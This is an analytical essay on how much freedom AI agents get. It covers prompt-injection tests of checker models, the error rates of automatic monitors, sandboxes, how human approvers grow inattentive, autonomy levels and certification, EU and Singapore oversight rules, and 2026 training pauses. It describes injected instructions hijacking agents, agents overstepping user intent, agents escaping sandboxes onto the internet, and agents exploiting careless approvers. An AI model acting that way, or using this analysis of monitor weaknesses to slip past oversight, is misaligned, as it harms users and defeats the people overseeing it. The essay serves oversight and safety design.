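Bans rarely help an agent finish a task, so anyone who looked only at task completion would remove nearly all of them. Looking only at safety is no better, because an agent without tools is harmless but can't do any work.

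Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and in its auto mode another model checks the agent's actions before they take effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 such attacks ten times each against several models.

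| Model | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic doesn't report how many ordinary tasks the agents completed. An agent that refused to open any web page would also have scored 0%, so the results don't show how much the checks interfered with ordinary tasks.

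These results also show little about what the checks add for Claude. If the average of 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the checks had almost nothing left to prevent. OpenAI's automatic review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42 out of 720. The difference between the two companies therefore comes mostly from the models, or from how the testers ran them. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the web browser, which left out safeguards that both companies build into theirs.

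### Limits on tools and data

Some designers try to make prompt injection harmless by limiting what an agent can do with the things it reads. In March 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a design called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. Another reads emails, web pages and files but has no tools, so it can only return pieces of information, such as a date. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece came from and can refuse, for example, to send a confidential file to an address from a stranger's email.

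Debenedetti and colleagues tested their defence, CaMeL, on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. It completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. In return, they can prove that planted text can't trigger a tool action that the security policy forbids. The proof doesn't cover attacks that only change what the agent tells its user, such as a misleading summary.

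Some tasks become impossible under any design of this kind. Suppose a user asks the agent to do everything on a list that a colleague has emailed her. The program has to be complete before anything reads the list, so it can't contain the steps the colleague listed. Letting emails add steps would make the task possible, but it would also let an attacker's email add them.

Other tasks fail simply because a tool or connection is missing. An agent without internet access can't download a library that its program needs. Some tasks can still be completed, but only if a person approves a step. To pay a bill that arrived by email, the agent has to pass an account number from an untrusted message to a payment tool, and the policy may require the user to confirm this. The limit then acts as an approval gate, which takes the user's time but still allows the task to be completed.

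The average loss of seven percentage points depends on the mix of tasks in AgentDojo. A company whose agents mostly handle requests that arrive by email would probably lose much more, and one whose employees spell out each step might lose almost nothing.

A sandbox is a cruder limit that confines the agent to part of the computer and lets it act freely there. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that lets the agent change files only in the current project and connect only to approved servers. Both restrictions are necessary. Without the network restriction, the agent could send out a user's secret keys, and without the file restriction, it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

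Without a sandbox, Claude Code by default needs the user's approval to change a file or run most commands. A sandbox limits these prompts to actions that would cross its boundary, which removed 84% of them in Anthropic's internal use. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command, and the sandbox removes only prompts about harmless ones. The user then has 160 prompts to read instead of 1,000, and each is more worth reading because one in 160 concerns a dangerous command.

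The 84% figure counts prompts and doesn't include tasks that the agent could no longer finish. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Sandboxing is not completely safe either, since Anthropic has also reported that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in this kind of containment.

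### What happens when an agent keeps asking

Users accept about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of building auto mode, and 97% according to the company's figures from August 2026. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97% of them if 97% were for harmless commands.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This isn't strong evidence either. People may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, whereas few have an opinion on how an agent should search a folder.

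A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands. The published totals imply the following numbers.

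| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Together they would have blocked 89.6%, so adding a person who reviews as these testers did would have barely improved on auto mode alone.

The testers also became less careful. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An approval gate depends on the user's attention, and each harmless prompt gives the user more reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too. Adding prompts for safety can therefore make users less likely to notice a dangerous command. But part of the decline may reflect differences between testers. Those who click quickly get through more prompts, so the people who saw a late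 dangerous command may have been less careful from the start.

The testers were working in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, but might also have clicked through thousands of prompts over several months. The results also don't include how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked, which matters because a checker that refused everything would have scored 100%.

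People who find approval prompts tedious often turn off some or all of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The average user therefore had much less protection than the strict default suggests.

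### How oversight changes with experience

Experienced users approve less and interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5% of turns, for users with about ten sessions, to around 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

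Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. This is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. Turns probably last longer without approval prompts, so users have more time to interrupt even if they watch no more closely. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up.

When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger, so the interruption rate measures how often users steer the agent and is only weak evidence of whether they would stop a harmful action in time.

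The agent's own questions are another form of oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But only 11% of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation, and it more often asked the user to choose between approaches.

Outside Claude Code, Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies run on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step is hard when a task has hundreds of them, so approval tends to disappear on the tasks where an agent has the most chances to make mistakes. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude estimated these percentages and had access to only part of each company's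 system, so the data might not show when a person checked the work later.

Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Employees may have intervened less because the agent was succeeding more and left them less to correct. The model, the product and the employees' skill could also all have changed during those months, so these figures don't show that intervening less made the agent more successful.

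### Letting another model approve

In auto mode, a program approves the agent's actions in place of a person. It allows harmless operations, such as reading files or editing within the project, without a check. Everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a language model that decides whether the user has authorised the action.

The model that checks the agent's proposed actions receives those actions and the user's messages. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could persuade the checker to make a bad decision, and anything the agent has read, since a web page could contain instructions aimed at the checker. As a result, the checker sometimes can't determine whether the agent found a file's name in a reliable source or made it up.

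The check has two stages. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and if it flags an action, the model reconsiders it with more reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
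| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Whether the second stage is an improvement depends on how common dangerous actions are. If, for illustration, one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 100,000 actions the second stage would prevent about 8,100 needless blocks and let about ten more dangerous actions through. At that rate, the second stage is worthwhile if one dangerous action does less damage than about 780 needless blocks. That is surely true of deleting a test file, but probably not of deleting a customer database.

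The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from about nine misses out of 52. The true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change but hadn't mentioned overwriting the project's history.

A needless block does less harm here than it would if it ended the task. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and can look for another way, whereas a robot's shield silently swaps an unsafe action for a safe one. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. At a rate of 0.4%, 500 actions would lead to two needless blocks on average. The extra check may also add a little delay and computing cost, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

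In its earlier account, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. The experiment with paid testers suggests that few people do this. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Two further comparisons in Anthropic's announcement favour auto mode but are harder to interpret. Among business customers who adopted it, users of auto mode submit about 25% more proposed code changes, but busy developers may be more likely to switch it on. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But if the system flags auto mode sessions more readily, for example because they contain blocked attempts, the auto mode percentage falls even if no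 less harm occurs.

### More code than people can review

Approval can also come after the agent finishes its work. Software companies usually require colleagues to review a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, before it is added. Agents write pull requests faster than people do, but the reviewers don't read any faster.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If everyone began splitting work into smaller pieces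 to meet the target, both groups' numbers would rise and the effect would cancel out.

The company reached its target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Because part of the rise happened across the whole company, He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase to AI, to about 1.46 times the earlier output. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

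Because the number of active developers also grew, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much, so the table converts them into numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming that the starting percentages describe that period.

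| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the average per reviewer rose only slightly. Most of the additional pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person, and the number without human review grew about ninefold. Automated tools reviewed much of what people did not, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

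If a stricter rule had required as much human review per pull request as before, and each reviewer had handled the same number, we estimate that the company could have merged roughly 150 pull requests instead of 310. This probably overstates the reduction, because reviewers may have had time to spare in early 2025. Still, the reviewers rather than the AI would have limited output.

After the announcement, AI-written pull requests that went to a human reviewer took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The number of review rounds stayed the same, so repeated corrections don't seem to explain the delay.

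He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change stayed roughly flat, and developers weren't noticeably more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change. But neither measure detects undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. Reviewing also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, and the study didn't measure how much of this knowledge the company lost.

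The result therefore fits two explanations. Human review may have caught few errors, so the company lost little by reducing it, or it may have caught many that automated review now catches. The company changed human and automated review at the same time, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Other companies might also see less extra output, because this one had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, where the gains were largest.

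### Rules that only tell the agent what to do

The easiest way to govern a language-model agent is to add instructions to its prompt. Instructions don't block any actions, but they can change how much the agent gets done.

In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested agents on 75 simulated healthcare tasks, with and without a procedure of about 5,200 characters that describes how to work through a case and which decisions to leave to people. The model, tools and tasks stayed the same. In a third of the tasks, the agent requests an insurer's approval for a treatment. In another third, it handles such a request for the insurer, and in the rest it manages a patient's care. The agent works with 20 simulated applications and passes a task only if the records meet every requirement at the end.

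| Model | Requesting approval | Deciding for the insurer | Managing care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 → 10 of 25 passed | 2 → 4 of 25 passed | 2 → 4 of 6 passed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 → 8 of 25 passed | Average score fell by 0.25 | No usable result |
| Kimi 2.7-code | 3 → 8 of 25 passed | Average score fell by 0.02 | Average score fell by 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 → 7 of 25 passed | 5 → 8 of 25 passed | 6 → 2 of 24 passed |

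Scores run from 0 to 1, so a drop of 0.25 is large. The procedure helped three of the four models request approval, but it clearly hurt Gemini's performance in deciding for the insurer and Kimi's in managing care.

The procedure also did not help weaker models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.330 without it and 0.333 with it. A smaller Qwen model passed two of 20 tasks without the procedure and one with it. When Johnson and Naimi replaced the procedure with a single sentence telling the model to check that its changes had been saved, it passed four. That sentence addressed the weaker models' most common failure, which was taking an action and moving on without checking whether it had worked.

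Johnson and Naimi attribute the pattern to spare capacity. A model has to keep track of the procedure while it works, so a weak model that already struggles with the task does worse, while a strong one can use the guidance. This is reasonable, but they don't measure spare capacity independently of the results, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strong models, gained little or nothing. The samples are also small. They ran each task once per condition, and when they repeated five borderline tasks, two results changed. Even the doubling from two to four out of 20 could easily be chance.

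In a smaller finding, Johnson and Naimi show how a rule can accidentally discourage caution. Agents could always stop, but the procedure told them to bring each case to its correct final status and never leave a decision blank, which made stopping look like failure. On some tasks a tool recommended submitting a request that the agent should have held back, and one model kept following the recommendation, even when told it could override the tool. When Johnson and Naimi rewrote the procedure so that refusing, gathering more information and escalating also counted as completing the case, the model went from failing the most stubborn of these tasks to a perfect score.

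More specific instructions worked better than the general procedure. Opus 4.8 passed 17 of 25 approval requests on a single attempt when given a description of what a finished case must contain, based on the case's own policy and published standards. These descriptions had been refined using failures on the same 25 tasks, so the result could partly reflect tuning to those tasks. When the descriptions left out the case-specific facts, the model passed 12, still twice as many as with no added instructions.

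All these results measure completion. Johnson and Naimi don't report harmful actions separately, so a procedure that left completion unchanged might still have made the agents safer, or less safe. They didn't test software-enforced permissions or real human approval, which could hinder agents much more or much less.

### Choosing a level of freedom

A company that has measured completion, harm and human time still has to weigh them against each other. One simple way is to express everything in money. If a completed task is worth v, a minute of human time costs w, and a harmful action costs H on average, the value of assigning one task to the agent is

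v × completion rate − w × minutes − H × harm rate

The numbers below are invented. A completed task is worth 40 euros and a minute of human time costs 1 euro. Delay costs nothing unless somebody has to wait.

| Level of freedom | Tasks completed | Tasks with harm | Human minutes per task | Value before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 90% | 2% | 1 | €35.00 |
| Automatic checks | 88% | 0.4% | 2 | €33.20 |
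| A person approves every step | 86% | 1.5% | 15 | €19.40 |
| Sandbox without internet access | 65% | 0.05% | 2 | €24.00 |

The best choice changes with the cost of harm.

| Average cost of one harmful action | No checks | Automatic checks | A person approves every step | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | **€34.00** | €33.00 | €18.65 | €23.98 |
| €1,000 | €15.00 | **€29.20** | €4.40 | €23.50 |
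| €10,000 | −€165.00 | −€6.80 | −€130.60 | **€19.00** |
| €100,000 | −€1,965.00 | −€366.80 | −€1,480.60 | −€26.00 |

With these numbers, the company should use no checks if harm costs less than about 113 euros, automatic checks up to about 2,630 euros, and the sandbox up to 48,000 euros. Above that, it shouldn't use the agent. The sandbox completes the fewest tasks, so a company that compared only the number of tasks completed would never choose it.

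Approving every step is never the best choice here if people click through most prompts, as assumed, because automatic checks complete more tasks, cause less harm and take less time. If people caught every harmful action, approval would be the best option when harm costs more than 9,200 euros, and the company could use the agent even where harm costs 100,000 euros. The value of human approval therefore depends far more on whether the person is attentive than on the 15 minutes it takes.

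The harm rate is usually the hardest of these numbers to measure. If no harm occurs in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The company would therefore need about 6,000 trials without harm to confirm that the sandbox's rate is no higher than 0.05%. Repeating the same trial helps less than running a new one. The 720 failed attacks on each Claude model in auto mode were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios. They rule out success rates above about 0.4% if the repetitions are independent, but only rates above about 4% if every repetition of a scenario gives the same result. That difference could reverse the company's choice. If automatic checks caused harm in 4% of tasks instead of 0.4%, and each case cost 1,000 euros, the company would lose 6.80 euros per task instead of gaining 29.20.

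## Deciding how much autonomy to permit

The result of weighing completed tasks against harm depends on who sets the limits, because a company may count only the harm it has to pay for. Suppose a harmful action costs 10,000 euros, of which the company pays 1,000 and its customers lose the rest. With the invented numbers from the earlier calculation, the company would choose automatic checks, but the sandbox would be the better choice if the customers' losses were counted too.

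Several parties usually set limits on the same agent. The developer decides when it must stop to ask for approval, the business that uses it decides which files and accounts it can reach, and the user may turn those requests off. Legislators add rules for some uses. When a company hasn't released a model, it makes nearly all of these decisions itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a group of its leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside experts can advise.

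### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role and illustrates them with an agent that helps write a research report.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
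| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent summarises or suggests things on request | Control the whole process |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent agree on a plan and divide the tasks | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approve or refuse, and choose beforehand what needs approval |
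| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read a log and use an emergency off switch |

The user can be another program, so even a level 1 agent may run without any person involved. Lawmakers who wanted a human in charge would have to add that requirement.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one work alone on a simple, well-defined task. So a better model doesn't have to be given more autonomy. But users can undo the developer's decision, and the growing use of automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users suggests that many do.

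They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes scales that grade autonomy by the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. The same word can mean nearly opposite things on two of these scales. An AI "consultant" contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas a user is a "consultant" when the agent leads and asks the user for advice. A rule permitting agents "up to consultant level" would need to specify the scale.

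Companies can base rules on such levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. It traces graduated scales to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work.

### Wide permissions with approval, narrow permissions without

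Suppose a company has a maintenance agent that can run any command on its servers but needs approval for each one, and a filing agent that can only move incoming invoices between folders but works all night without needing approval.

The filing agent is at level 5 if its owner can only read the log and switch it off. The maintenance agent is harder to place. If it makes its own plans and the user only accepts or refuses them, the user is an approver, which suggests level 4. But a level 4 agent asks only about obstacles and consequential actions, whereas this one asks about every action, and Feng and colleagues describe an agent that must do that as having low autonomy. Their scale combines who plans the work with how often the agent needs permission, which usually go together but don't for this agent.

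The maintenance agent is below level 5 in any case, yet it can do far more damage than the filing agent. Suppose each agent takes 200 actions a day, and one in 1,000 of the maintenance agent's commands would destroy data. If the approver catches 14% of these, about the share that the paid testers caught in Anthropic's experiment, the agent destroys data roughly every six days. An approver who caught 95% would reduce that to about once every 100 days. If the filing agent misplaces 1% of invoices, it makes two mistakes a day, but somebody can correct each one by moving the invoice back.

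A governor that limited all agents to level 4 would therefore forbid the filing agent and allow the maintenance agent. Limiting the degree of restriction instead wouldn't help, because it is 0 for the maintenance agent. The governor needs to know what an agent can reach, what happens without a person's consent, and whether that person pays attention.

### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that developers obtain autonomy certificates for their agents. A certificate would be a digital document that gives the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The process has three steps:

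1. The developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level.
2. An independent body, such as a government institute or a non-profit organisation, runs its own private tests.
3. The body issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or better evidence.

A new tool or a different environment would invalidate the certificate, though a minor update might need only a quick review. Other developers could use certificates to decide which agents to combine. If all the agents in a system were at level 1, each would wait for a person to give it a task. If all were at level 5, they might hardly communicate, and people would find the system hard to steer.

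The certificates could also correct a weakness in companies' safety rules, which often depend on whether a model can complete a dangerous task on its own. An agent that fails alone but succeeds after its user clicks "approve" once is about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

Feng and colleagues suggest determining an agent's autonomy level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first works on test tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a threshold, it is at level 5. If not, a user provides approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The help it needed determines its level.

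This procedure has a serious flaw, which is that it treats needing help as if it were asking permission. Suppose an agent deletes files without asking, and is so unreliable that it completes the required share of tasks, T, only when a person takes over part of the work. It would be rated level 2, although nobody has a chance to stop a deletion before it happens. A certifier could correct for this by also counting the consequential actions an agent takes without prior approval. The level also depends on the choice of T. An agent that completes 70% of tasks alone is at level 5 if T is 60% and at a lower level if T is 80%, even though its behavior is the same.

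### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) want to rule out the highest level of autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they grade agents by what the model controls in the surrounding program. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At the next three levels, the model decides, respectively, which of two branches the program follows, which tool to run and with what inputs, and whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

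Their argument has the following parts, of which they leave the last premise implicit.

1. Each step up the scale transfers control from people to the system.
2. The more control people give up, the greater the risks to people.
3. People can have the benefits of agents while keeping some control, and full autonomy adds no clear benefit.
4. Developers shouldn't build something that adds serious risk and no clear benefit.

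Mitchell and colleagues argue against building fully autonomous agents, but they do not oppose agents in general. They consider the balance of risk and benefit better for semi-autonomous agents.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but the definition of the highest level is unclear. In the table by Mitchell and colleagues, an agent reaches that level by creating and running new code, which today's programming agents do routinely. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A programming agent in a secure sandbox would be fully autonomous under the table but not under this definition. The filing agent, which runs without supervision but never writes code, isn't fully autonomous under either, although it is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The argument is much more plausible for agents that can escape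 every limit than for all agents that write code.

For the second premise, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions and news reports, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They give several reasons to expect risk to rise with autonomy. An error in one step can spread through all later steps, and actions that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. Security changes most at the highest level, where an agent writes its own code and can create security holes that no developer foresaw. At the four lower levels, developers control which code the agent can run, so they can block a dangerous connection.

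These mechanisms are credible, but the review doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. The premise is also most reliable when only the level changes, so it doesn't imply that the filing agent is more dangerous than the maintenance agent.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, and perhaps more useful for problems such as climate change. But they find no clear benefit in the final step to full autonomy, where people lose the ability to refuse. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. In such cases, a small chance that a person catches an error can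 justify a long delay.

### What critics of the argument can reply

Mitchell and colleagues mention the view that artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most intellectual work, would be fully autonomous and could help to solve problems such as hunger. If so, banning full autonomy could mean losing important benefits. They answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. That is reasonable if control sacrifices little of the benefit, but opponents of a ban argue that it might sacrifice more. Suppose an agent can decide 1,000 appeals against refused medical treatment in a day, and the available staff can review 200. If a person must approve each decision, 800 patients are left waiting, and some of them may suffer more from the wait than from the agent's errors.

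The comparison also has to include human errors. If the agent decides three appeals in 1,000 wrongly and tired staff decide ten wrongly, letting staff overrule it could increase the number of mistakes. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that when information is too complex for the user to understand, intervening may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. They still think the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

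Feng and colleagues see another possible exception for agents in a closed environment, where nothing they do can affect the outside world. This exception assumes that the environment really is closed. It looks weaker after autumn 2026, when OpenAI had its own agents attack its research systems and the agents found ways out of sandboxes and onto the internet.

One can also accept that full autonomy is dangerous but doubt that human control, as organisations practise it, is much safer. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about level 4, where a bored user may approve everything. They add that an agent with its own goals could exploit this to gain more autonomy.

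Human control can also be too slow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes programs that monitor the company's models in training and aim to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that in September 2026 an automatic shutdown failed to trigger and staff stopped a run two and a half hours after the alert.

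This reply seriously weakens the third premise, because a person who approves everything provides neither the safety of human control nor the speed of full autonomy. But it doesn't show that full autonomy is acceptable. An organisation whose staff can't review an agent's actions properly could instead give the agent fewer permissions, which often seems better. Mitchell and colleagues themselves ask for more than a person who clicks a button, including reliable ways to override an agent and to verify that it can't override its limits.

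### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it to carry out, or do both.

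As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated results;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

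The requirement of a safe state matters because stopping isn't always harmless, as in the smart home where inaction leaves the heating on.

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, not its autonomy. One group of high-risk systems has listed uses, such as selecting job applicants, grading exams, assessing credit and some police work. The other group is AI that serves as a product, or as a safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety check, such as a lift. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

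The maintenance agent probably falls outside Article 14, unless the servers control something like a power grid. An agent that ranks job applicants is covered even if it only produces a list for a manager.

Neither group has to comply yet. The duty was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products from 2 August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

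Once Article 14 applies, it will be difficult to reconcile with level 5. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects applicants by email overnight, and its owner can only read the log or switch it off. The off switch might satisfy the requirement that a person be able to stop the system, but nobody could override a rejection before the applicant received it. At level 4, a manager could have to approve each rejection. This would meet Article 14's wording more easily, but approving 500 rejections in ten minutes would hardly be effective oversight.

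The Act requires developers to help people stay aware of automation bias. This is sensible, but it may not be enough for overseers as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers. Article 14 also doesn't define "commensurate" with numbers, such as a maximum response time or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. This lets the same rule cover an exam grader and a lift, but it leaves developers and authorities to argue about what is enough.

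The word "commensurate" also implies that a less risky system needs less oversight. This is the closest Article 14 comes to the principle of least restriction. The article requires a minimum level of human control but doesn't require anyone to remove checks that achieve nothing.

### Singapore's limits on what agents can reach

Singapore published rules specifically for agents on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, calls the framework the first of its kind. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts as assessing and bounding risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly.

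The part about bounding risks comes closest to restriction in Oesterle's sense. An organisation should first choose a suitable task for the agent, then limit its autonomy and its access to tools and data, and then require human approval at important checkpoints. This order makes sense when approvers are unreliable, because an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have.

Under this approach, the company would first ask why the maintenance agent needs to run every command on every server. If the agent's job is to restart crashed programs, the company could allow only that and require approval in unusual cases. The filing agent could probably continue to work alone, since its narrow permissions already limit the harm it can do. For these two agents, Singapore's approach gives more useful guidance than a cap on autonomy would.

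However, the framework has less legal force than Article 14. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that use third-party agents, while Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Singapore can also revise its guidance quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records a new version on 20 May 2026, four months after the first, whereas the EU's duty won't apply until more than three years after the AI Act entered into force.

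A voluntary framework works best where the organisation would suffer from its agent's mistakes. It offers less protection in the example at the start of this section, where customers bear nine tenths of the harm, unless they can recover their losses from the company.

### When the only allowed action is to do nothing

A pause is the most extreme restriction because it stops an agent from acting at all. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, mostly after agents had gone beyond the limits of tests or training runs and in some cases reached other organisations' systems. None of these pauses stopped all of a company's work. The table lists what the companies said about each pause.

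| What the company paused | Length | Condition for resuming | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-horizon model (reported in July) | Not given | New tests, more training, monitoring of whole tasks, more control for users | None given |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release (reported in August) | Two weeks | More secure research environments, wider monitoring | "Great cost and delays" from the new security standards, without a figure |
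| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | No separate figure |
| Anthropic: tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities | Briefly for internal tests; no length given for external ones | Better isolation, automatic detection of escapes, new rules for outside testers | None given |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some remained paused on 31 August | Automatic detection; manual review for some | None given |
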